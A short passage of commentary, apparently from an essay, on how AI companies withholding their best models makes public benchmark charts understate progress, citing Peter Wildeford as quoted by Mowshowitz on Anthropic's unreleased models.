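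Pauses make the public record harder to interpret. Most charts of AI progress include only models that outsiders can test. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when its unreleased models are included. If companies hold back more of their best systems, public scores could stop rising while the unreleased models continue to improve.
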